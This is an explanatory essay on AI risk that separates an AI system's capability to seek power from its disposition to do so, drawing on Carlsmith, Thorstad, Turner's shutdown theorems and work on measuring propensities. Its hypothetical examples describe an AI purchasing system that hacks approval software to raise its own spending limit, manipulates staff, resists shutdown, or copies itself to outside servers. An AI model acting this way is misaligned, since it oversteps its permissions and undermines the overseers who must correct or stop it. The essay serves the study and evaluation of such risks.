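# Confusing the capability to seek power with a disposition to seek it

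## The abilities a power-seeking AI would need, and where the confusion arises

In the literature on AI risk, power-seeking means active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. Examples include copying itself onto outside computers, misleading the people who oversee it, and resisting their attempts to shut it down. Whether a system does these things depends partly on its capability, which is what it would reliably succeed at if it tried. It also depends on its disposition, which is how readily it tries as incentives and cues vary. The two are easy to confuse, and someone who confuses them can trust a dangerous system or refuse to build a harmless one.

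Much of the vocabulary comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith sets out six premises that together imply that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of that at about 5% when he published, and at more than 10% a year later. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), but treats Carlsmith's version as a leading one.

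### What Carlsmith means by power-seeking

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, computing hardware, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Seeking power is not in itself a fault, since a company may want its software to make money. The worrying cases are attempts to gain power that the designers did not intend and that come from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock has failed, but it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Carlsmith compares that kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and the kind he worries about to an employee stealing from the company.

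A bad objective does not always lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that should supply two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, which could do real harm in town B. But it does not try to hack into extra computers to improve its routing, and it does not resist when people move to take it off the grid, so they can find the fault and correct it. A system trying to keep its position would work against them, possibly with more skill than they have. This is why Carlsmith considers power-seeking the most likely way for a malfunction to become a permanent catastrophe.

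### The three properties of a system that could do it

Most software could not seriously attempt to gain power, whatever its objectives. Carlsmith therefore limits his argument to systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which he calls APS systems.

Carlsmith defines a system as having advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done very well, bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. The system need not excel at all of these, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. He deliberately keeps the threshold low, so the definition includes some systems that would pose little threat by themselves.

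Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A clear example is a person who works out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then goes. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan because a user asked for one does not either, unless it chose that output to promote some objective of its own.

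A planner has strategic awareness if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and it would use the answers in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

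None of these definitions includes a wish for power. Agentic planning requires objectives, so it is more than a skill, but the objectives can be anything. Strategic awareness requires only that the system understand what power would do for it. Carlsmith's premises also separate capability from disposition. The first is that APS systems will become possible and affordable to build. The fourth is that some of them will seek power in damaging ways, and it relies on another premise about how hard it will be to build APS systems that would not. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), likewise separates the question of why an AI might seek power from the question of why it might succeed. They write that success depends on high skill at tasks useful for gaining power, and that the system need not be conscious or have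 humanlike desires.

### How much of this an ordinary job requires

The skills that gaining power draws on, its component abilities, make a fairly short list:

- planning over many steps
- modelling how people, rivals and institutions behave
- persuading and negotiating
- acquiring and managing resources
- hacking
- scientific and engineering work

AI systems already have some of these abilities to a marked degree. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk from their models, a level that includes automating an attack from end to end. These abilities are not the only routes to power. Bales and his co-authors point out that AI systems could also gain it through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people hand it over, as a military might hand over control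 of its drones.

The list is awkward because much of it also appears in job advertisements. A manager might plan the work of several departments, bargain with suppliers, divide up a budget and monitor competitors. O*NET OnLine's *General and Operations Managers*, a profile in the US government's database of occupations, rates the importance of such a job's activities and skills on a scale that runs to 100. The table pairs some of those scores with possible forms of power-seeking that Carlsmith lists. The pairing is loose, and most of the skills would serve several of the purposes.

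| What the manager does | Importance | What the same skill could serve in a bid for power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organises, plans and prioritises work | 80 | Breaking out of a contained computing environment |
| Monitors and controls resources and spending | 72 | Building up money or computing power |
| Resolves conflicts and negotiates | 72 | Getting people to do things for the system |
| Sets long-range objectives and strategies | 71 | Making people more reliant on the system |
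| Notices how others react, and why | 69 | Misleading people about the system's goals |
| Persuades others | 66 | Manipulating political debate |

The job also requires knowledge of rivals. About half of the managers surveyed for the O*NET profile called their work highly or extremely competitive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes marketing managers as estimating demand for their own organisation's products and for what competitors offer.

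The overlap is incomplete, since programming scores only 13 in the manager's profile and an automated manager could presumably do without any talent for hacking. It is also unclear how far a list of human skills applies to machines. Carlsmith warns that claims of the form "humans use ability Y for task X, so an AI doing X will need Y" have a poor track record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for instance, managed with little of the broad situational understanding that people might have expected driving to require.

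He also sketches how a company might automate its chief executive with no single strategic planner inside. One system would predict long-term earnings, another would propose plans, a third would predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth would break the chosen plan into tasks. Together they would pursue the company's earnings within the law, though no one system would do so alone, and they would plan with strategic awareness because the job requires it. The caution about human skills therefore applies less to management than to driving. Much of what a manager produces is plans, bargains and allocations, and it is hard to see how a system could produce them without being able to plan, bargain and allocate.

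### The proposal that the overlap threatens

An obvious safety measure is capability separation, which means building systems that keep economically useful abilities but lack those needed to seek power. In Carlsmith's example, a system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems about as useful for curing cancer as a system with all of these skills, and much less dangerous. To separate capabilities, developers can, for example, filter what a model learns from or train particular knowledge out of it afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both methods among current safeguards, but warns that training knowledge out can be fragile and can damage other abilities.

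The cancer researcher is a favourable example because its job requires few of the dangerous skills. A developer could remove its ability to hack and lose little. But a manager needs most of the dangerous skills, since the job involves planning ahead, negotiating and anticipating competitors. Carlsmith expects much valuable work to be like this. Leaving such work to humans, or not doing it at all, would reduce the risk but make AI substantially less useful. How worthwhile it is to separate the dangerous skills from the useful ones depends on the mix of jobs and on how much of the danger comes from the skills themselves.

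### Two ways to confuse ability with motive

One form of the confusion is to infer that useful AI systems will be disposed to seek power because their work requires the same skills that power-seeking does. Suppose a company installs an AI purchasing manager that bargains well, stays within budget and often guesses what competitors will bid. A director notices that the system would need these same skills to take over the firm, and concludes that sooner or later it will try. The skills are evidence of what an attempt might look like and how far it might get, but they don't yet show whether the system will make one. The company's human purchasing manager has the same skills, and the director does not infer from them that she is planning to take over the firm.

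Thorstad makes the point with the example of a bank robbery. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Concluding that he would rob the bank requires a further assumption about his goals, beyond the opportunity and the usefulness of the money.

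Carlsmith makes a more serious argument than the director's. It relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for so many final goals that capable agents will tend to pursue it. This adds a premise about goals, which the director left out. Carlsmith also restricts his version to APS systems that already plan in pursuit of problematic objectives, and he presents it as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. Thorstad thinks even this version fails. They disagree about how goals lead to behaviour, and neither treats skill as proof of motive.

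The opposite error is to take away an ability and conclude that the motive is gone too. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. Carlsmith pays Bob for the work but does not give him access to the company's bank account. As long as Bob is bad at hacking, the account is safe, but he wants money as much as before. If Bob later learns to break into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider doing so, even though his motive has not changed.

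Now suppose that, during testing, the purchasing system keeps breaking into the approvals software to raise its own spending limit. The developers remove its hacking skills and the break-ins stop. The system can no longer raise its limit that way, but the developers would be wrong to conclude that it no longer seeks a higher one, because whatever made a higher limit worth pursuing is still in place. The system negotiates all day, so it may find it easier to talk a tired finance officer into raising the limit than it was to break into the software.

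The two errors lead to different bad decisions about what to build. The director will think that a system's inclination to seek power grows in step with its usefulness. He may reject a system that would never have sought power, or pay to have its abilities reduced. He will also see little point in working on its objectives, since he believes any competent system will end up seeking power. The developers who removed the hacking skill are likely to relax too early. They may skip the work on objectives and training because the symptom has gone, then restore the skill in the next version when customers ask for it. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to keep making leading systems more capable, and he warns that safety strategies that depend on limiting capability may therefore become outdated.

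Many of the rules AI companies have set themselves depend on what a system can do. In the company safety frameworks that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, OpenAI's risk categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, and Amazon's safeguards depend on "critical capability thresholds". Some others, including Google's, also cover misalignment or loss of control. Capability thresholds make sense, because a system that cannot do much damage will not do much damage, whatever it is disposed to try. But a low score doesn't show what the system would attempt with more skill or wider access. The Singapore agenda accordingly pairs "dangerous capability and propensity assessment", where propensity means disposition. A company considering the purchasing system would want both assessments before deciding whether to withhold a skill, change the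 training, or leave the system as it is.

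## Ability, disposition, opportunity and action defined

A company assessing its purchasing system needs to distinguish ability and disposition, as defined earlier, from opportunity and action. Opportunity is the access, permissions and circumstances that make an attempt possible. Action is an actual attempt to gain or keep power, whether or not it succeeds. The purchasing system might be able to alter its own spending limit (ability), be ready to do so whenever the limit blocks a large order (disposition), and have a login for the approvals software (opportunity). It might still never have made an attempt, because no large order has come up yet.

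Philosophers still disagree about what it means to be able to do something. These definitions are also hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to try to do something.

### Skills that work in two directions

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes powers that have one effect from powers that can have two opposite effects. A hot thing can only heat, but medical skill can produce health or disease, because a doctor who understands health also understands its absence. He thinks every skill based on reasoned knowledge can produce opposite effects, though the two are not equally central to it. Medicine is by nature concerned with health, and only indirectly with disease, as the absence of health.

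Three chapters later, Aristotle asks what determines which effect occurs. If medical skill had to act whenever it met something it could act on, as heat does, a doctor standing beside a patient would have to produce everything her skill can produce, and the patient would become healthy and ill at the same time. That is impossible, so the skill alone cannot determine what the doctor does. "There must, then, be something else that decides," he writes, and he identifies it as desire or will. Once the doctor decisively wants one of the two results, she will bring it about, provided that a patient is present and in a suitable state. He sees no need to add "if nothing external prevents it", because a skill is a power to act only under certain conditions, and those conditions already exclude interference.

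The director who expected his purchasing system to take over the firm did not consider what would determine how it used its skills. Skill at persuasion serves both honest bargaining and manipulation, so something besides the skill must determine which of them a system does. Aristotle's argument does not establish what that is in an AI. It might be a lasting objective, or only the instructions a user typed a moment ago. The argument is also compatible with skill and desire influencing each other, since a doctor who learns about poisons may come to want things she did not want before.

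### What it means to be able

Many modern philosophers define ability with a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) examines a version in which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This definition keeps ability separate from motive because it leaves open whether she will ever try.

The conditional analysis of ability has two well-known problems. First, a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely still has the ability to make putts like it, even though it is false that she would have made this one if she had tried. Second, the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagines having a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would succeed in taking one from the bowl if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. The conditional is true of him, yet it still seems wrong to say that he can take the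 sweet.

We can handle the golfer's case by requiring success in a large enough share of attempts, which is why the definition of capability includes the word "reliably". Lehrer's case is harder, and it matters for AI systems that seem unable to consider certain actions at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from any court and without a racket has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she stands on the baseline with a racket and a ball. On one view, specific ability is general ability plus a further condition, such as opportunity. In the rest of this report, "ability" without a qualifier means general ability, so a system does not lose an ability when someone takes away its password.

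In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional to language models. A model is able to do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way software picks words from the model's predictions. The clause about explanation stands in for "trying" and does not require the model to have a will or any experience of effort.

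They propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of 23 and 34, and it answers 57. If the model is trying to add, its answer should change when the question changes in a way that matters to addition, such as 23 becoming 24, and stay the same when the change does not matter, such as "plus" replacing the plus sign. Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question is. The model again gives the right answer, but it would also give 57 for 24 and 34, so it was not trying to add. An evaluator following this procedure runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that were not attempts, and checks how reliably the rest succeed.

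The distinction between trying and succeeding helps explain some ordinary practices in machine learning. Showing a model a few solved examples can help it identify which task to attempt, while prompting it to reason step by step mostly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Harding and Sharadin apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that adjusts a model towards outputs that people prefer. After this training, a model produces hate speech in far fewer settings, but light retraining or a cleverly worded prompt can bring it back. They conclude that the training mostly changes how often the model tries to produce hate speech, and that the model remains about as likely to succeed when it tries.

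The test has acknowledged limits. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that would lead to identical behaviour in every circumstance. Some abilities are so specific that every change to the input matters, which leaves no irrelevant change to test. Behaviour alone never fully shows what best explains an output, so evaluators may also need to look inside the model.

### Demands and incentives

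The conditional account explains what an ability is, but says little about how to describe the readiness to use it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat the two in parallel. They start from the philosopher's notion of a disposition, which is a stable property of a thing that consists in what the thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile while it sits safely on the shelf, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. They require three things of any disposition:

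- Some property of the system and some property of its circumstances must together cause the behaviour.
- The disposition must come in degrees.
- It must be possible to compare systems with respect to it, even if nobody has tested them in identical circumstances.

To measure a disposition, an experimenter holds the system fixed, varies its circumstances, and records how the probability of a behaviour changes. They write that probability as

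p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, π (pi) stands for the properties of the context, and θ (theta) stands for the hidden properties of the system. The expression means "the probability of v, given this context and this system". For fragility, v is breaking, π is mainly the force of the blow, and θ covers whatever makes the glass easy or hard to break. An experimenter can find out how fragile similar glasses are by striking them with increasing force, without knowing how θ works.

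Some of the contextual properties in π are demands, which make the behaviour harder or easier to carry out. Examples are the number of digits in an arithmetic problem and the number of separate weaknesses that an attacker has to link together in a cyberattack. Other properties are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to attempt the behaviour. For a harmful request, these include whether the prompt presents the harm as justified, whether the user seems vulnerable, whether a refusal would disappoint the user, and whether anything suggests that someone is watching. Voudouris and colleagues define a capability as a disposition whose probability of showing itself varies with the demands, and a propensity as one whose probability varies with the incentives. They say researchers should measure power-seeking by how unsafe behaviour changes "as incentives or situational cues vary".

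Some invented numbers show why the sorting matters. Suppose two purchasing systems each manage to raise their own spending limit in 1% of test runs. System A tries in 2% of runs and succeeds in half of its attempts. System B tries in 50% of runs and succeeds in one attempt out of fifty. In both cases:

probability of success = probability of an attempt × probability that an attempt succeeds = 1%

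Suppose the company installs new approvals software that is easier to break into. If the rate of attempts stays the same, System A can succeed in at most 2% of runs, because it rarely tries, while System B could succeed in as many as 50%. If the company instead leaves the software alone and gives both systems stronger reasons to want a higher limit, System A could reach 50%, while System B can't get past 2% however often it tries. An evaluator who looked only at the 1% couldn't tell the two systems apart.

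The example assumes that easier software does not make either system try more often, which may well be false. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities "conceptually independent", but this is a claim about definitions, and the two can still change together. One change to the context can also be both a demand and an incentive. If the company switches off its monitoring, a break-in becomes easier to complete, because nobody interrupts it, and more tempting, because nobody will find out. An experimenter who varied only the monitoring could not tell which of these effects had changed the behaviour.

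They acknowledge that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features of a maths problem make it hard for a language model, or which cues most strongly bring out deception. They also say there may be other useful ways to divide up the context, such as by the time or tools available. Opportunity seems to belong here. A system with no route to the approvals software won't break into it at any level of difficulty or temptation, so a graph of break-ins against incentives would be a flat line at zero, as it would be if the system had no inclination to break in.

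On this account, both capability and propensity are dispositions. Many philosophers use the word this broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "ability", "capability" and "tendency" among the terms for roughly the same thing. In discussions of AI risk it is more convenient to use "disposition" only for propensity, which is what it means below.

### The definitions applied to five cases

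The table applies the four notions to two burglars (one in prison), an honest locksmith and two language models. Most entries need some qualification.

| Case | Ability | Disposition | Opportunity | Exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A locksmith who never burgles | Yes | Apparently not | Often | None |
| A would-be thief who cannot pick locks | No | Yes | Often | Failed attempts, if any |
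| A skilled burglar in prison | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| A chatbot that writes a plan for seizing power when asked | To write the plan | Not from the plan alone | Depends on its tools | None |
| A model that plays a power-seeker on request | Depends on the model | At most a narrow one | Depends on its tools | Pretended, unless the tools are real |

We know that a locksmith could burgle a house because he opens doors all day for people who have lost their keys. Voudouris and colleagues suggest a similar approach to abilities that are too dangerous to test directly: test harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolate. They compare this to how engineers estimate what load will break a material without breaking it. But the locksmith's clean record is weaker evidence about his disposition, because it covers only the incentives he has met so far, and he may never have been short of money.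 When we call him honest, we are predicting what he would do if he were in debt and a customer left jewellery on the table.

**The would-be thief** shows why v should be an attempt rather than a success when we measure disposition. If v were successful burglary, he would score zero and look as harmless as the locksmith. Even counting attempts could mislead, since he may know his limits and not bother with locked doors. To find his disposition, we would have to make burglary easier, for example by leaving a door open, and see what he does as the incentives vary. An evaluator testing whether a clumsy AI system would seek power has the same problem and can likewise make the forbidden action easy.

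The burglar in prison keeps his skill and his inclination, but the walls stop him from breaking into houses. Philosophers would say that the prison masks his disposition. Their standard example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a fragile glass in packing material. It would not break if struck, but most people still want to call it fragile. Some philosophers disagree, and say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. A common reply is that a disposition depends on what the thing is like in itself, so an exact duplicate of the glass must be equally fragile wherever it is.

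This reply is especially natural for software, because the duplicates exist. A company can run one copy of a model in a sealed test environment and give another copy access to its payment system. If the sealed copy behaved well because of the seal, the copy with access has the same disposition and nothing to mask it. It therefore seems best to say that the sealed copy has the disposition too.

Masks can also hide abilities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce the harmful output, but the model and filter together cannot deliver it. Whether the system has the ability therefore depends on whether we count the filter as part of it. They suggest treating a component as part of the model if evaluators hold that component fixed in every test. A company that always runs the filter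 can reasonably assess the combination, but the result will not apply if someone steals the model without the filter.

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot how an AI might take over a government, and it writes a detailed and plausible answer. The answer demonstrates an ability that would be useful to a power-seeking system. It doesn't show that the chatbot could carry out the plan, which might require months of persuasion and a good deal of luck. It is also almost no evidence of a disposition to seek power. To test whether the chatbot is trying to gain power, we can vary the situation and see whether its behavior changes. If the novelist asks for a plan to open a bakery instead, the chatbot will write that with the same diligence. If the novelist changes a detail that affects whether the chatbot itself would gain power, without changing the request, the answer should stay the same, because the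 output is directed at answering the novelist.

The chatbot, like the language model in Carlsmith's business plan example, is not planning agentically. But a programmer could connect the unchanged chatbot to software that carries out each step of a plan, reports the result and prompts the chatbot for the next step. The combined system makes and carries out plans, so we can ask what it is disposed to do, even though neither component was a planner before. According to Harding and Sharadin, it seems appropriate to treat especially complex surrounding software as creating a new model. An assessment of the chatbot alone would not cover the combined system.

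Suppose a user asks a model to play a rogue AI in a game, and the model writes that it is copying itself to a server in Iceland. Philosophers call something like this mimicking. In an example from David Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it, and a person who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish ends up broken, as a fragile one would, but it was never fragile. Similarly, the model's message resembles the behaviour of a power-seeking system, but the model wrote it because of the user's request, and would presumably stop writing about servers if the user asked it to play a different character.

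The comparison is imperfect, because a readiness to act like a power-seeker on request is part of how the model responds to cues. If the model is connected to a real server and copies itself there as part of the game, it has actually attempted to spread, which its designers may not have intended. We can reasonably ascribe a narrow disposition to this model, one triggered by a particular kind of request. A model that did the same thing across many tasks, without being invited to, would have a much broader disposition. The two models could produce identical transcripts in the game, so we have to vary the cues to tell them apart.

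### A planner that never considers power

We can say what evidence would settle each of the five cases. It is harder to tell whether a system that plans well but never considers a power-seeking option lacks an ability or a motive. Suppose the purchasing system compares thousands of ways to fill an order, and none involves raising its own limit, hiding information from the finance department or making itself difficult to replace. These options never come up, so the system never rejects them.

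Some versions of the case are easy to settle by asking the system what a purchasing manager could do with a higher spending limit and how to get one. If it answers poorly, it does not understand what power would do for it, so it lacks an ability. It would probably also do worse at its ordinary work, because a purchasing manager has to notice when a supplier is trying to become impossible to replace. A system that did not understand why a supplier would want this would often lose to suppliers who did.

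Suppose instead that the answers are good, and that the system routinely predicts such moves by suppliers. It knows what power is for and how to get it, but doesn't use this knowledge when it plans its own actions. If a human manager could recognize a bribe but never thought of offering one, we would usually call her honest rather than unimaginative. By this standard, the system lacks the motive to seek power. But Carlsmith defines strategic awareness in terms of the models a system uses to make its plans. If the system's knowledge about power never enters those models, it may lack strategic awareness, which sounds more like a missing ability.

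We could try to settle the question by experiment. If the system starts to consider raising its limit when the stakes go up, then its disposition was weak rather than absent. If it does so when it has more time to plan, then perhaps demands were the obstacle, because its earlier search was too short to reach such options. But if it does so after a hint such as "remember that limits can be changed", we would not know whether the hint had lowered a demand by making the option easier to find or supplied an incentive by suggesting that someone would welcome it.

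Lehrer's example of an aversion to red sweets raises the same problem in an extreme form. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model trained so well that it would never try to produce hate speech, whatever anyone typed. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, in which case it still has the ability under the simple conditional. But they find it natural to say that the training has removed the ability, and they are unsure whether the conditional is definitely true or false for such a model.

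They mention a possible repair from work on human abilities. Someone is able to do X if some action is practically available to her and she would do X if she tried that action. For a model that produces text, they suggest, an action is practically available to the extent that the model is likely to produce words that count as performing it. This deals with the perfectly trained model, because hate speech is no longer available to it. But it makes ability hard to separate from disposition, since a measure of disposition records roughly how likely a model is to begin an action. If availability depends on that likelihood, a strong enough disinclination becomes an inability by definition.

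The simple conditional seems the better choice for assessing risk, even though it gives an odd answer about the sweets. Under it, the planner that understands power but never considers seeking it has the ability but lacks the disposition. A company that recorded the planner as unable might give it wider permissions and overlook that a new prompt or retraining could bring the missing options into its search. Harding and Sharadin suggest in passing that the amount of retraining needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard it is to elicit. That measure would be useful here, because if a few minutes of retraining made the planner consider seizing control of the budget, the company would want to know, whether it had described the planner as lacking the ability or the disposition.

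Behaviour that does occur can also be hard to interpret. Suppose the purchasing system buys a supplier's entire stock of a component, and the firm's competitors can no longer get any. The system may have overestimated demand, or it may have been trying to gain control of the market, which nobody had asked it to do. Only the second would be power-seeking. Varying the circumstances would help to distinguish them. A system that had merely overestimated demand should buy less after someone corrects the forecast, while a system seeking control might find another reason to buy. But a system seeking control might also buy less for a while because someone was now checking its forecasts. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to attribute behaviour to objectives. An evaluator who reports that a system "sought power" is therefore often choosing the best available explanation, and another evaluator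 with the same logs could reasonably choose a different one.

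## Why "it could seek power" does not imply "it will"

The director who feared his purchasing system argued from what it can do to what it will do, so he needs more premises to connect the two. Written out, the argument might go like this:

1. The system has the component abilities needed to gain power.
2. It makes plans, and those plans drive its behaviour.
3. It cares about outcomes far enough ahead that power gained now could still affect them.
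4. Having more power would help it bring those outcomes about.
5. It considers plans for gaining power.
6. Nothing else in its motives outweighs the advantages of those plans.

Therefore, when it has the opportunity, it will try to gain power.

This version is roughly valid, allowing for the occasional irrational choice. But the director argued only for the premise about abilities, and if any of the other premises is false, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

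The added premises condense a longer set of conditions that Carlsmith published in February 2025, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He sorts these conditions into agency prerequisites (the system plans, acts on its plans and considers seeking power), motivation prerequisites (it cares about outcomes over a long enough time) and incentive prerequisites (seeking power is the better choice overall by its own standards). The essay partly corrects his earlier work, including the 2021 report, in which he thinks he moved too quickly from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek it".

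A system could also come to value power for its own sake, perhaps because power was so often useful during training. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but treats it as a separate argument, because it depends on a specific guess about what training produces rather than on power being useful for many goals.

### Planning and patience

A system can be good at planning and still not act on its plans. A chatbot, for example, can write a business plan on request without carrying it out. Carlsmith also requires that the system stick to its plan. People often fail at this, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. A purchasing system that planned on Monday to win control of the budget, but by Wednesday was only comparing paper prices, would make little progress toward that goal.

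The system must also care, at least a little, about what happens in the world. A system that cared only about never quoting a false price would have little use for power. But this condition is easy to meet. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants only to act in ways some ideal judge would approve of. If the judge would tell it to bring about a certain outcome, power could help it do so.

How far ahead an AI plans matters because power takes time to acquire and use. An AI that has to finish a piece of code in ten minutes might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it may not have time. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future. Some jobs require longer planning, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Developers could also create long-term goals by accident,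 if they train a system to be harmless and it takes that to include preventing harm in the distant future.

Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already plan, act on their plans, follow through and care about outcomes, at least weakly. He finds it harder to tell whether they look far enough ahead or consider seeking power. He expects future agents to meet all these conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AI workers that can run long projects.

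The director was therefore partly right. A company that builds a system with a manager's skills will probably also build one that plans and cares about results, because the job requires both. But the job doesn't require the system to have goals that unauthorised power would serve, or to lack strong motives against gaining that power. Carlsmith finds it much less clear that these last two conditions would hold, even for AI agents far more capable than any human.

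### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the most serious attempt to fill this gap. In a 2012 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard examples. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it has been destroyed, so it has a reason to survive. An agent that wants more paperclips has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since it would probably make fewer paperclips with different ones. Money, information and computing power help with almost any goal.

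This argument starts from goals, because power is useful only to an agent that wants something. Someone who knew only that a system was skilled at negotiation and hacking could not use the argument to predict anything. The argument is ambitious because it depends little on which goals the agent has, provided that the agent has some and pursues them sensibly.

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third:

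- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad happily pursues money by earning a monthly salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. The director's conclusion requires Goal Pursuit, and an argument that AI will end human control requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Both are much harder to defend than Goal Realization.

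### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the argument a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad explains in detail. Without assuming any particular goal, they take the values an agent could place on its possible situations, rearrange those values in every possible way, and ask which choice is best under most of the arrangements.

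A small example shows how this works. Suppose the company orders its purchasing system to shut down. The system can comply, or it can stay on and then settle on either supplier A or supplier B. Assume that it cares only about which of these three states it ends up in, and that it values one of them at 3, another at 2 and the last at 1. There are six ways to assign the values:

| Value of being off | Value of supplier A | Value of supplier B | Best choice |
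| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, although nobody gave the system a desire to survive. Shutting down is best only if the system prefers being off to both of the other states. If the system had nine suppliers to choose from, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

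Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from there by acting as well as possible. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If the six rows of the table are equally likely, the power of being on is the average of the better supplier's value, 16/6 or about 2.7, and the power of being off is 2.

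Turner and colleagues prove two general results. First, if one state's options include a copy of another's, meaning that they match after some relabelling of the outcomes, the first state gives the agent at least as much power under most arrangements of the values. Here "most" means that at least as many arrangements favour the first state as favour the other. Second, under certain conditions, moving towards the larger set of options is also at least as likely to be the best choice, in the same sense. Many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so shutdown is usually not the best choice. They infer that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

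The results depend on the assumptions that the agent always makes the best choice for its goals, that its world has a fixed and finite set of states, and that every rearrangement of its values counts equally. The model does not include designers or a training process. It also holds ability constant, so the system in the table is equally competent in all six rows. The system shuts down as ordered in two rows, and only its goals differ between those rows and the ones where it stays on.

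### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One reason is that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about taking power from people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that capable agents may tend to preserve their options, but who argues that disempowering humanity might close off options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Another reason is that "power" in the theorems means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

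These points weaken the argument for catastrophe, but a milder worry remains. A system that resists an authorised shutdown is already trying to keep power in a way its designers did not intend, even if it has no goal of ruling anyone.

Thorstad also argues that the supposed threat might be easy to fix. Suppose that, instead of switching the purchasing system off, the company offers it a permanent sleep mode with 98 internal states. Together with the two suppliers, the system now has 100 states it could end up in, 98 of them in sleep mode. By the earlier method of counting, sleep is best under 98% of the arrangements, so the company could make nearly any system safe by adding enough sleeping states. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that the sleeping states are all much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what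 the agent would choose.

A defender of the theorems could reply that we should count only differences that matter to the agent, and that being on leads to more of those than being off. This seems right for many goals, but it requires an assumption about what agents are likely to care about, and the counting method was supposed to make such an assumption unnecessary.

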